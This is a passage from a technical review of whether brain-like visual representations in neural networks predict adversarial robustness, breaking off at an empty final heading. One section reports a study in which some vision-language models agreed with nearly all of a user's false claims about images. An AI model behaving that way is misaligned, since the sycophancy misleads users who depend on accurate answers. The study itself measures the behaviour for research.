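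Brain-Score's neural benchmarks are at least as varied as this. They cover V1, V2 and the later areas V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). More than 20 of the V1 benchmarks each test one property of V1 cells, such as preferred orientation or receptive field size. Others use fMRI, and Hoak and colleagues found that these tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness. The Freeman and Ziemba benchmark, which Dapello and colleagues used to measure V1 explained variance, has only a small weight in the average, so the average could correlate weakly with robustness even if that benchmark correlates strongly.

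The text of the published version also no longer singles out the V1 benchmark. Among individual neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT correlate most strongly with robustness at the two smaller attack sizes, and the Freeman and Ziemba V2 benchmark does at the largest. Hoak and colleagues conclude that brain-like texture processing matters more for robustness in later visual areas than in early ones. The colour scale on the map of individual correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests that even the strongest are moderate and well below the 0.85 reported in 2020.

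The change in statistics may explain part of the difference between versions. The earlier version used Pearson correlation (r), as the other studies did, and the published version used Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation depends on how far apart the networks' values are, while Spearman depends only on their rank order. In a hypothetical set of ten networks, nine conventional ones have adversarial accuracies from 1% to 9% and V1 scores from 26% to 34%, with no correlation between the two. The tenth is adversarially trained and has an accuracy of 50% and a V1 score of 45%. Across all ten, the Pearson correlation is 0.86, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.27. The correlation for a benchmark on which a few very robust networks stand out would therefore fall after such a change. The sample also changed, from 118 networks to 144, which may account for some of the difference.

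Differences in how well networks classify ordinary images may also explain the strong results for V4 and IT at small attack sizes. A very weak attack leaves much of a network's accuracy intact, so accuracy under that attack partly reflects accuracy on ordinary images. Networks that classify objects better also tend to fit V4 and IT better, according to the paper on straightening. Nearly all the engineering scores also correlate strongly with adversarial accuracy at the smallest attack size, and most of these correlations fall as the attack grows. Dapello and colleagues accounted for this by dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on unmodified images. Hoak and colleagues did not make this adjustment, so their correlations do not separate robustness from general skill at classification.

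### What the V1 benchmark can confirm

The Freeman and Ziemba V1 benchmark uses the recordings from the 2020 study. Its images come from 15 families of texture, each with 15 texture samples and 15 samples of noise with the same spectrum (*Layerwise complexity-matched learning*). When Hoak and colleagues correlated this benchmark with robustness, they tested the original finding with new networks and a new attack, but with the same neurons. If these neurons or textures happen to favour robust networks, both studies would share that bias.

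Kong and colleagues tested the opposite combination, with new neurons but the same attack and similar networks. Together the two studies address most of the ways the first result could have been a fluke. A full replication would use new recordings, a wider range of networks and AutoAttack at once, which neither study did.

Hoak and colleagues take the benchmarks that best predict robustness as a sign that robust networks process texture more as people do. For the V1 and V2 benchmarks, that interpretation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The images are textures, but the score measures how well a network's activations predict neural responses to them. A network could score well because it matches the neurons' preferred orientations and frequencies, which would matter for any image.

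They also compared the networks on all the benchmarks together using t-SNE, which places networks with similar scores close together on a flat map. The robust networks formed a tight cluster, while most vulnerable networks were scattered. They take this to mean that networks can be vulnerable in many ways, but only a narrow range of score profiles goes with robustness. The cluster is good evidence that the full set of scores contains information about robustness. But networks that share a training method could also cluster for that reason, whether or not their resemblance to the brain protects them.

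### Transformers and other recent networks

The networks in the 2020 and 2022 studies were all convolutional, and nearly all were trained on labelled photographs. More recent comparisons include vision transformers and networks trained on images paired with text, but they do not measure the original correlation.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compares 14 networks, of which eight are convolutional, three are vision transformers and three combine vision and language. For each person and brain region, the researchers chose the layer that best predicted the fMRI responses. They perturbed images to change the predicted brain response rather than the network's label. As in the conference abstract on encoding models, the networks differed more in their sensitivity to small perturbations than in their prediction scores. When prediction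 scores barely differ, noise can hide a real relationship with robustness, so a correlation across modern networks is hard to find with these scores alone.

A more detailed score may separate such networks better. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) measures which dimensions of a brain region's responses a network can recover, using predictions from one brain to another as the reference. It compares four versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels, on images alone, on images with captions, and for robustness under an L2 limit. The robust version had the highest score and recovered the different dimensions most evenly. This agrees with the V1 results, but the comparison includes only one robust network, and the paper presents its survey of models as an illustration of the method, not as a definitive ranking.

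Robustness can also mean good performance on images unlike those in training. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* relates this performance in 70 ImageNet networks to their fit to human visual cortex. It uses effective robustness, the part of the performance that exceeds what a network's ordinary accuracy would predict. This corrects for general skill more carefully than dividing one accuracy by another. However, these images are not adversarial, and a network can improve much more in one kind of robustness than in the other. One ResNet50 in the study by Dapello and colleagues was trained on adversarially chosen noise and on photographs with altered textures. It correctly classified 52.6% of images with common distortions, compared with 38.8% for the conventional version, but only 17.3% under white-box attack, compared with 16.4%.

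### Resistance to manipulative prompts

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, extended the question to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. They tested whether models more similar to early visual cortex are more resistant to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each of 12 models received 6,400 prompts that made a false claim about a photograph, such as denying that a visible object was there. If the model disagreed, a second message put more pressure on it. The share of false claims that a model agreed with ranged from 3.7% to 99.5%.

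The researchers measured each model's similarity to the brain by using its visual component to predict fMRI responses from eight people. Across all regions, similarity did not correlate significantly with sycophancy (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). For early visual cortex the correlation was −0.441, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.740 to −0.031. A permutation test, which shuffles the sycophancy rates among the models to see how often chance produces a correlation this strong, gave p = 0.071. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the test counted only correlations in one direction. The early visual region also includes human V4, so the score is not specific to V1 or even to V1–V3.

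With only 12 models, a single model can change the correlation substantially. PaliGemma2-10B has the lowest early visual score and the highest rate of sycophancy, and without it the published scores give a correlation of about −0.32. SmolVLM-500M and SmolVLM-256M also fit the proposed explanation badly. Their early visual scores are similar (0.350 and 0.329), but SmolVLM-500M gave in to 3.7% of the claims and SmolVLM-256M to 98.6%. Shah and colleagues report a stronger link for prompts that deny an object's existence (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). This was the only significant result among 30 combinations of brain region and prompt type, and chance alone would produce one or two. It is not significant after the correction for 30 tests that their method calls for.

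Even a firm result about manipulative prompts would concern a different vulnerability from the one adversarial perturbations exploit. A perturbation changes the image and therefore the visual component's activations. A manipulative prompt leaves the image unchanged, so the visual component gives the same output whether or not the user tells the truth. The failure occurs when the language component combines that output with the user's false claim. The attack also doesn't use gradients to search for a harmful direction, so resistance to it is weak evidence of resistance to PGD or AutoAttack.

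### The studies compared

The table covers the studies that correlate a brain score with resistance to some form of attack.

| Study | Networks | Brain data | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues | 30 convolutional, 3 adversarially trained | 102 macaque V1 neurons (Freeman and Ziemba) | PGD: L∞ 1/1020, L2 0.15, L1 40 | r = 0.85; 0.73 without the adversarially trained networks |
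| Kong and colleagues | 40 convolutional, 14 trained for robustness | 166 macaque V1 neurons (Cadena and colleagues) | PGD, same limits | R = 0.772; 0.696 with ridge regression |
| Hoak and colleagues, earlier version | 118, mixed designs | Brain-Score, including the Freeman and Ziemba V1 benchmark | AutoAttack: L∞ 0.25/255 to 1/255 | Neural average explains up to 13% of variance; V1 benchmark strongly positive |
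| Hoak and colleagues, published version | 144, mixed designs | Brain-Score, including the Freeman and Ziemba V1 benchmark | AutoAttack, same limits | Neural average explains 2.9% to 9.4%; strongest neural benchmarks are for V4, IT and V2 |
| Shah and colleagues | 12 vision-language models | fMRI from eight people, V1 to human V4 | Prompts with false claims about an image | r = −0.441 with sycophancy; permutation p = 0.071 |

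## Confounds in the choice of networks, attacks and images

The correlations between V1 scores and adversarial accuracy come from networks that other people built for other purposes, so networks with high V1 scores may also differ in their training, their architecture or their accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers must also choose an attack, a set of test images and the scale at which to present them. Any of these differences or choices could create a spurious correlation or inflate a real one.

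### Clusters of adversarially trained networks

Take eight invented networks, four with conventional training and four with adversarial training:

| Network | Training | V1 explained variance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | conventional | 26% | 10% |
| B | conventional | 26% | 20% |
| C | conventional | 30% | 10% |
| D | conventional | 30% | 20% |
| E | adversarial | 38% | 50% |
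| F | adversarial | 38% | 60% |
| G | adversarial | 42% | 50% |
| H | adversarial | 42% | 60% |

Within each group, networks with higher V1 scores are no more robust than the others. Across all eight, however, the correlation is 0.92, because the adversarially trained networks have higher values on both measures. In general, for two groups,

r = √(BₓBᵧ) + r_w · √((1 − Bₓ)(1 − Bᵧ)),

where Bₓ is the share of the variance in V1 scores that lies between the groups, Bᵧ is the same share for accuracy under attack, and r_w is the correlation within the groups. (The formula assumes that the same group is higher on both measures.) In the example, Bₓ is 0.90, Bᵧ is 0.94 and r_w is 0, which gives √(0.90 × 0.94) = 0.92.

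The correlation that Dapello and colleagues found was still 0.73 among the 27 networks left after excluding the three adversarially trained ones, so those three did not produce all of it. The 27 include a ResNet50 trained on adversarially chosen noise, but it is hardly more robust than the conventional version, so it does not stand out as the three did.

Removing the most extreme points narrows the range of both measures, which lowers a correlation even if the slope stays the same. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 therefore does not show that the relation is weaker among conventional networks. Comparing the slopes with and without the three networks would settle this, but the paper gives only correlations.

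The question remains open for the second study, because Kong and colleagues compared 26 conventional networks with 14 robust ones but did not report the correlation within either group. Their overall correlation of 0.772 could arise without any relation within the groups if, for example, the difference between the groups accounted for 90% of the variance in adversarial accuracy and 66% of the variance in V1 predictivity. Their supplementary table lists both measures for every network, so anyone can calculate the within-group correlations. Until someone does, the evidence for a relation among conventional networks comes mainly from the 27 networks in the 2020 study.

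Another of their results suggests that the relation is not steady. When they compared networks adversarially trained with increasingly large perturbations, V1 predictivity rose until the L2 limit reached 0.5 and then levelled off. Training with larger perturbations can still make a network more robust to large attacks, but it no longer makes it a better predictor of V1.

Training method may also explain the cluster of robust networks on the t-SNE map by Hoak and colleagues. They coloured the map by adversarial accuracy. Colouring it by training method and architecture would be a simple way to check this explanation. The gap around the cluster is also weak evidence of a real separation, because t-SNE keeps similar networks together but distorts larger distances.

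### Networks from the same family

The usual confidence interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a 95% interval of z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3).

For r = 0.85 and n = 30, z is 1.256 and the margin is 0.377. Converting the two ends back gives an interval from 0.71 to 0.93.

The formula assumes n independent networks, but Dapello and colleagues name only eight architecture families. Two DenseNets of different depth use the same kind of building block and usually have similar training, so the second adds less information than a network of a new design would. Nobody has estimated how many independent networks the 27 are equivalent to, and the table shows how much this number matters.

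| Independent networks that the 27 are worth | 95% interval for r = 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| 8 (one for each named family) | 0.05 to 0.95 |

Even the most pessimistic interval is above zero, but it would leave the strength of the relation almost entirely unknown. The p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for the correlation across all 30 networks rests on the same assumption of independence, so it also overstates the evidence. A larger sample does not necessarily avoid the problem, since the 144 networks that Hoak and colleagues tested include various versions of ResNet and VGG.

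Shared ancestry can also create a correlation between V1 scores and robustness. Suppose one family of networks has larger first-layer filters than another, and that larger filters both improve the match to V1 and make a network harder to attack. A comparison across the two families would then show a correlation, even if V1 scores and robustness were unrelated among networks with filters of the same size. Researchers could check for this by averaging the networks within each family, or by resampling whole families instead of single networks when calculating the confidence interval. None of the three studies reports such an analysis.

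In the best published control for architecture, Kong and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 each with an adversarially trained version of the same design. In both pairs the robust version predicted V1 better (p < 0.01). Neither architecture nor the training photographs, which all came from ImageNet, can explain these differences. However, the p-values come from resampling the V1 neurons 10,000 times. The advantage is therefore unlikely to depend on which neurons the experimenters happened to record, but it might not reappear if someone trained the four networks again. Because the networks in each pair differ in adversarial training, the comparisons also cannot explain why some conventional networks are more robust than others.

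Training length could be one reason for the correlation between V1 scores and robustness among conventional networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that training a network after its training loss has stopped falling can improve its accuracy on new images but severely damages its robustness. Different groups trained the publicly available networks on different schedules, and the correlational studies did not match the networks for training length. This would explain the correlation only if longer training also lowered V1 scores, which is possible but untested.

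Training data is a smaller concern in the two studies that found strong correlations, because nearly all their networks were trained on ImageNet. Differences in data therefore cannot explain much of the correlations, but the correlations may not hold for networks trained on other images.

### Attack strength

The weakest L∞ attack in these studies changes each colour value by at most a quarter of a step on the 8-bit scale, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the perturbation away. An attacker could use it only by feeding unrounded values directly into the network. The L2 and L1 limits allow larger changes to a few values, which can survive rounding. For instance, an L2 limit of 0.15 allows a single value to change by 38 steps.

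Such tiny perturbations mainly test how steeply the loss rises around an image. For a small enough δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL,

and the largest increase that an L∞ limit of ε allows is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* uses this approximation to link vulnerability to the size of the gradient. It breaks down for larger perturbations, because the gradient changes along the way. A network can have a shallow slope near an image and a steep one slightly further off, so a correlation under the weakest attacks need not carry over to stronger ones.

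The correlation of 0.82 under attacks four times as large is inconclusive, because those attacks reduce the accuracy of conventional networks to almost zero, leaving little difference among them. If a stronger attack in the invented example reduced networks A to D to 0% and left E to H unchanged, the correlation would rise from 0.92 to 0.94, even though the data would no longer contain any information about differences among the conventional networks. Dapello and colleagues do not report the correlation at this strength for the other 27 networks.

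The weakest attacks, by contrast, hardly affect the three adversarially trained networks, so differences among those networks reflect how well they classify ordinary images rather than how well they resist attack. No single attack strength separates the networks within both the adversarially trained group and the other group. Finding the perturbation size at which each network loses half its accuracy would put them all on one scale.

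A weak attack can also miss perturbations that exist. One reviewer of the paper by Dapello and colleagues objected that they used only PGD, and not a strong version of it, because its steps were small enough to get stuck at a local peak of the loss. The reviewer was mainly concerned with the paper's V1-based networks, whose gradient masking is a separate issue, but the objection also applies to the correlation if PGD fails more often on some networks than on others. Dapello and colleagues had checked four versions of ResNet50 and found that accuracy generally stopped falling after about 32 steps, half the number they used. Running PGD for longer would therefore have changed little, at least for these four. A different kind of attack might still have found perturbations that PGD missed.

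Input resolution could also link vulnerability to the V1 score. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that, before training, a network's vulnerability to small perturbations grows with the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of its architecture. A network that takes images 299 pixels wide has 1.78 times as many input values as one that takes images 224 pixels wide, so it would start out about 1.33 times as vulnerable. The padded V1 test images that Kong and colleagues used would also fill only 1.8% of its input, instead of 3.2%.

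In practice this cannot explain much of their correlation, because most of the networks take 224-pixel images. Kong and colleagues varied the resolution of the test images from 40 to 80 pixels, but they tested only how this affected the eigenspectrum, not whether it changed the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness.

### Accuracy on unmodified images

Dapello and colleagues tried to account for accuracy on unmodified images by dividing by it, which raised the correlation to 0.94. Dividing by a variable is not the same as controlling for it, though, as three more invented networks show:

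| V1 explained variance | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 33% | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 0.38 |

All three networks are equally accurate under attack, so the V1 score doesn't predict that accuracy. It still correlates at more than 0.99 with the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy on unmodified images, because the networks with higher V1 scores happen to be less accurate on unmodified images. Dividing by that lower accuracy gives a higher ratio, which makes these networks look more robust.

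A partial correlation avoids this by removing from both measures whatever accuracy on unmodified images can predict. If V is the V1 score, A the accuracy under attack and C the accuracy on unmodified images, it is

r_VA·C = (r_VA − r_VC · r_AC) / √((1 − r_VC²)(1 − r_AC²)).

Controlling for accuracy on unmodified images would reduce the correlation of 0.73 to zero only if the product of r_VC and r_AC reached 0.73, for example if accuracy correlated at about 0.85 with both of the other measures. Neither study reports a partial correlation, but the supplementary table from Kong and colleagues contains all the values needed to calculate one.

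The rise to 0.94 still rules out the explanation that better classifiers simply have higher V1 scores and therefore more accuracy left after an attack. In that case, dividing by accuracy on unmodified images should have weakened the correlation. But the correlation may have risen because networks with high V1 scores are less accurate on unmodified images, as the adversarially trained ResNet50 is. Dapello and colleagues report the 0.94 only for all 30 networks, so the three adversarially trained ones may account for some of the rise.

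Another weakness of the ratio is that it compares networks on different sets of images. It is roughly the share of a network's correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A poor classifier may be correct mainly on easy images, where it has a wide margin and an attack needs a larger perturbation to succeed. Testing all networks on the images that every one of them classifies correctly would remove this advantage.

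Another reviewer asked Dapello and colleagues whether V1 scores also predict accuracy on images with common distortions such as blur and noise, and the researchers replied that they generally do not. This is better evidence against general quality as the hidden cause, because if a high V1 score were only a sign of a good network, it should also predict accuracy on distorted images.

### Test images, scale and the choice of layer

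The V1 score in the 2020 study depends on responses to textures and noise, which robust networks might happen to represent well for reasons that have little to do with V1 as a whole. Kong and colleagues found a similar correlation with images that include photographs, so the first study's textures cannot fully explain it. But most of their images were textures that Cadena and colleagues had synthesised using features of VGG-19. Networks with features similar to those of VGG-19 may have an advantage on such images, and the sample includes several VGG networks. This would not obviously favour robust networks, so it probably adds noise to the correlation more than it inflates it.

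The photographs were also greyscale. An adversarial perturbation can change the red, green and blue values separately, including in ways that leave brightness almost unchanged. A score based on greyscale images does not measure how a network responds to such changes.

The assumed field of view is a more serious concern, because a wrong assumption could favour robust networks systematically. Take a filter that responds best to stripes repeating every 5 pixels, in a network with an input 224 pixels wide:

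| Assumed field of view | Preferred spatial frequency |
|---|---|
| 6.4 degrees | 7.0 cycles per degree |
| 8 degrees | 5.6 cycles per degree |
| 16 degrees | 2.8 cycles per degree |

Few V1 cells prefer frequencies as high as 7 cycles per degree, while many prefer frequencies near 2.8. The same filter therefore looks unlike V1 under one assumed field of view and typical of V1 under a larger one. If the assumed field of view is too small, all networks appear to have filters that are too fine, which favors networks with coarser filters. Robust networks tend to have coarser filters, so part of their higher V1 scores could come from the assumption.

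The correlation appeared at both 8 and 6.4 degrees, but these values are close, and the two studies used different recordings. Neither study reports how the correlation changes over a wider range. Cadena and colleagues tested three scales, but only on VGG-19, which had conventional training. A fairer comparison would score every network at several fields of view and keep each network's best result, as researchers already do with layers.

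Choosing the best layer also biases the comparison toward networks with more layers, because they have more chances of a lucky score. Suppose all layers of a network are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of ten scores will then exceed the true value by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest of fifty by about 2.2. The real bias is smaller, because layers of the same network are tested on the same neurons and images and so share much of their error.

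Dapello and colleagues avoided this bias by scoring the chosen layer on separate images. Kong and colleagues did not, but the robust and conventional networks in each of their matched pairs have the same number of layers, so the bias cannot explain why the robust ones score higher. They also found that shallow to middle layers predict V1 best in all 40 of their networks, so a high score does not come from a late layer that happens to fit the data.

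### Whether the correlation is specific to V1

The reviewer who asked about distorted images also asked whether robustness correlates with similarity to other visual areas. Dapello and colleagues report the correlation only for V1. If scores for V2, V4 or IT predicted robustness equally well in the same 30 networks, the finding would apply to similarity to the visual system in general, not to V1 in particular. The strong results for V4 and IT in the comparison by Hoak and colleagues give some support to this broader interpretation, although they may partly reflect accuracy on unmodified images.

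Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, argue that even without these confounds, it remains unclear whether a high regression score means that a network and a brain compute their responses in a similar way. They propose testing how well a model can control neurons instead. Researchers use the fitted model to make images that should raise or lower a neuron's response by a known amount, show them to the animal and record the neuron's response.

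Prince and colleagues apply this to a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust version, using neurons in IT. The same experiment in V1 would be a stricter test than another correlation across public networks, because it would hold the architecture constant and use images derived from each model's own predictions. A network could not then score well just because a fixed set of textures suited it.

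## Spatial frequency and the eigenspectrum as common causes

Kong and colleagues examined two possible common causes of V1 similarity and robustness in their 40 networks. One is the spatial frequencies that a network's units prefer. The other is the eigenspectrum, the list of variances of a layer's activations along its principal components, from largest to smallest. Later components mostly carry fine detail, so a layer whose variances fall off slowly should contain many units that prefer high frequencies.

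### Scoring preferred frequencies against V1

Kong and colleagues measured each unit's preferred spatial frequency much as a physiologist would measure a neuron's. They showed each network 1,000 Gabor patches, covering every combination of ten orientations, ten phases and ten spatial frequencies from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image. This range corresponds to 0.4 to 8.75 cycles per degree, assuming a field of view of 6.4 degrees. They recorded from the layer that best predicted V1, using only the unit at the centre of each map because all units in a map share a filter. They averaged each unit's activations over orientations and phases to get its tuning curve, which gave its preferred frequency.

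For V1 they took the preferences of 101 cells from a histogram that De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell published in 1982. The score is one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here is the calculation for an invented network, with the frequencies grouped into five ranges instead of ten and the percentages rounded:

| Preferred frequency (cycles per degree) | V1 cells | Network units | V1, cumulative | Network, cumulative | Gap |
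|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.4 | 12% | 15% | 12% | 15% | 3 |
| 1.4 to 2.8 | 39% | 25% | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 2.8 to 5.6 | 37% | 25% | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| 5.6 to 8 | 9% | 10% | 96% | 75% | 21 |
| 8 and above | 4% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is 22 points, so the score is 0.78. To imitate a recording session, the researchers calculated the score for 150 randomly drawn units and averaged it over 1,000 such draws.

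The conventional ResNet-50 scored 0.763 and the adversarially trained one 0.817. For ResNet-18, the scores were 0.771 and 0.790. Both differences are small, and the ResNet-18 difference is about half the standard deviation between single draws. The adversarially trained networks had more units that preferred about 3 cycles per degree, as many V1 cells do, but many of their units still preferred the highest frequency tested.

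The patches stop at 56 cycles per image, but an input 224 pixels wide can carry up to 112. A unit that prefers 80 cycles would probably respond most to the 56-cycle patches and so be counted as preferring 56. The score therefore does little to distinguish networks tuned to frequencies that are slightly too high from those tuned to frequencies that are much too high.

### How much of the correlation this score explains

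Across the 40 networks, the spatial-frequency score correlated with adversarial accuracy at 0.544 and with V1 predictivity at 0.663. If it were the only reason why V1 predictivity and adversarial accuracy go together, their correlation should be about 0.544 × 0.663 = 0.36. The observed value is 0.772. The partial correlation, controlling for the spatial-frequency score, is

(0.772 − 0.544 × 0.663) / √((1 − 0.544²)(1 − 0.663²)) ≈ 0.65.

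A complete explanation would have left no association. With 40 independent networks, the 95% interval for the remaining association would run from 0.43 to 0.80, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The same formula gives a partial correlation of only 0.07 between the spatial-frequency score and adversarial accuracy after controlling for V1 predictivity. But this result depends on the regression method. When Kong and colleagues used ridge regression to fit V1 and to choose each network's layer, the spatial-frequency score correlated at 0.624 with adversarial accuracy and 0.565 with V1 predictivity. The partial correlations with adversarial accuracy are then 0.53 for V1 predictivity and 0.39 for the spatial-frequency score, each controlling for the other. With both methods, V1 predictivity remains substantially correlated with robustness after controlling for spatial frequency, but spatial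 frequency clearly adds to the prediction only with ridge regression.

Controlling for a poorly measured property removes too little of its influence. Suppose that only a share ρ of the variance in the spatial-frequency score reflects the property that matters, and that the rest is error unrelated to the other two measures. The property's true correlations are then the published ones divided by √ρ, which changes the result as follows:

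| Share of the score's variance that reflects the property (ρ) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |

At ρ ≈ 0.47 the partial correlation reaches zero. A score that was about half error could therefore hide a complete explanation.

Nobody has estimated ρ for this score. Random sampling of units adds little error, since the score is an average over 1,000 draws. A larger concern is that the score may be a poor measure of how much fine detail a network uses. It covers one layer, records where a tuning curve peaks but not how broad it is, and keeps only the largest gap between two distributions. The correlations shift when the layer is chosen differently, which suggests that this matters. So 0.65 is probably too high, though the score would have to be rather poor for the true value to be near zero.

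A partial correlation also cannot show whether low-frequency tuning causes robustness or adversarial training produces both. The adversarially trained networks have higher values on all three measures, so the correlation would shrink in the same way in either case. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the frequencies that a network uses and measure the effect on its robustness.

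### Robust networks and low frequencies

There is plenty of evidence that robust networks use less fine detail. According to Kong and colleagues, Yin and others found in 2019 that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise but more sensitive to noise at low and middle frequencies. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (2023), Li, Ortega Caro and others found that networks trained to match neural data relied more on low frequencies. They also reported that pushing networks towards low frequencies could itself improve robustness.

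*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian et al., 2023) proposes a more specific version of this idea. People recognise objects using a band of middle frequencies one octave wide (its upper limit is twice its lower limit). Noise inside this band severely impairs recognition, while noise outside it has little effect. Conventional networks use a wider band, and those that concentrate more on the human band tend to be more robust.

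Relying on low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust, however. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compared an adversarially trained network with one trained only on low-frequency information. Both relied on low frequencies to classify images, but the second had no resistance to 20 steps of PGD. This makes sense because PGD is a white-box attack that follows the network's gradient. If the network ignores fine detail, the gradient points to coarse changes instead. Ignoring a band of frequencies limits the attacker's options, but the network also has to be stable in the bands it still uses.

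Relying too little on fine detail can also hurt a network's performance. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) filtered test images to see which frequencies networks needed. Networks with biologically inspired designs improved most when middle frequencies were added, and they handled fog and contrast changes well. Adversarially trained networks did extremely poorly on those distortions, which the paper attributes to overreliance on low frequencies. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reported that removing high frequencies makes models' behaviour more like people's, but behaving more like people on ordinary images does not imply resistance to attacks.

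### Changing the frequencies that a network uses

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, ran the most thorough intervention so far. They started from networks trained to match fMRI responses in seven human visual areas, from V1 to higher areas. Earlier work had found these networks to be more robust than controls. To find which frequencies each network relied on, they attacked it with PGD and measured how the power of the successful perturbations was divided among frequencies. Because the size of the perturbation is limited, the attack should concentrate its power at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

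Compared with an ordinary baseline network, the brain-trained networks and their controls differed in several bands, and these differences tracked gains in robustness:

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation between reliance on the band and robustness |
|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 comes from about ten networks, but it is hard to dismiss as chance. To test whether the relationship is causal, the researchers trained new networks to rely on particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of every frequency outside the chosen band. This keeps the amount of each frequency in the image but destroys the arrangement that makes objects recognisable, so only the chosen band remains informative.

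Networks biased towards the human band became less robust than the baseline, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. Their perturbations did shift towards that band, so the training had worked as intended. Biasing networks towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly, even though it shifted the frequencies they relied on much further than brain training had. A bias towards both bands, which resembled the profile of the brain-trained networks more closely, also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues found no gain in robustness, even with a low-frequency bias, when they filtered the images instead of scrambling them.

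They also ran the reverse test, scrambling one band and leaving the others intact. Scrambling the human band reduced the networks' robustness somewhat, and scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image reduced it more. Low frequencies therefore contribute to robustness, but a network can rely on them heavily without becoming much more robust.

If reliance on low frequencies is a common cause of robustness and similarity to V1, the biased networks should also have become more V1-like. Shao and colleagues compared each network with human V1 using representational similarity analysis. Most of the biased networks matched V1 about as well as the baseline did. One, trained with a strong bias towards a range of low frequencies, matched it modestly better, but its gain was far smaller than that of the network trained directly on V1 responses. A weak common cause would produce this kind of small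 effect on both robustness and V1 similarity.

Most of the 101 macaque V1 cells also prefer frequencies between the two bands. For an image spanning 6.4 degrees, the human band corresponds to about 4.4 to 8.75 cycles per degree, and the band below 3.5 cycles per image lies below 0.55 cycles per degree. A network could therefore rely more on either band without its tuning becoming much more like that of V1.

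These experiments do not rule out spatial frequency altogether. They changed the training images, which affected the whole network, whereas Kong and colleagues measured tuning in one early layer. Such training also does not discourage a network from relying on fragile patterns within the favoured band. Dapello and colleagues tested an early layer more directly by removing the high-frequency filters from networks with a built-in model of V1. Still, Shao and colleagues' results are enough to reject the simple version of the account, in which shifting a network's reliance to the right frequencies makes it robust.

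### Why the eigenspectrum might matter

The second candidate comes from recordings in mice. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded the responses of about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 to large sets of images. The variance along the nth principal component fell approximately as

λₙ ∝ n^(−α), with α close to 1.

The variance falls faster across components when α is larger. With α = 1, the 100th component has a tenth of the variance of the 10th. With α = 0.5, it has almost a third, so a much larger share of the code's variance lies in late components. The variance of natural images also follows a power law, but the neurons' power law was not simply a result of this, because it persisted when the researchers equalised the variance across the images' components.

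Stringer and colleagues proved that a code for stimuli that vary in d dimensions can be smooth only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. In a smooth code, a small enough change in the stimulus always produces a small change in the responses, without abrupt jumps in slope. The bound is 2 for d = 2, 1.2 for d = 10 and 1.02 for d = 100, so it approaches 1 for stimuli as varied as natural images.

A simplified calculation shows where the bound comes from. Suppose each component varies like a wave across the space of stimuli. The number of different waves with a frequency below k grows as k^d, so the nth component has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The squared slope of a wave is proportional to its variance times its squared frequency, which gives

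n^(−α) × n^(2/d) = n^(2/d − α).

The sum of these terms over infinitely many components is finite only if the exponent is below −1, that is, if α > 1 + 2/d. If α is smaller, the fine components together make the slope unbounded, even though each has little variance. A tiny change in the stimulus can then change the responses drastically, much as an adversarial perturbation does in a network.

The resemblance has limits. A real network has finitely many units, so its slope is always finite, and a low α can only suggest that the slope is large. Exceeding the bound is also necessary but not sufficient for a smooth code. Most importantly for adversarial attacks, the spectrum describes how responses vary across natural images, while an adversarial perturbation usually moves an image in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. A layer could therefore have a steep spectrum across photographs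 and still be very sensitive to changes in those directions.

Later work has also questioned the link between smoothness and robustness. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025) proves that a large population can represent a stimulus well even if its responses are not smooth. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely noisy responses identify a stimulus. The result concerns noise and may not apply to adversarial attacks, because an attacker chooses the worst direction instead of a random one, and the later layers of a network may read out their input far from optimally.

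### Spectra in macaque V1 and in networks

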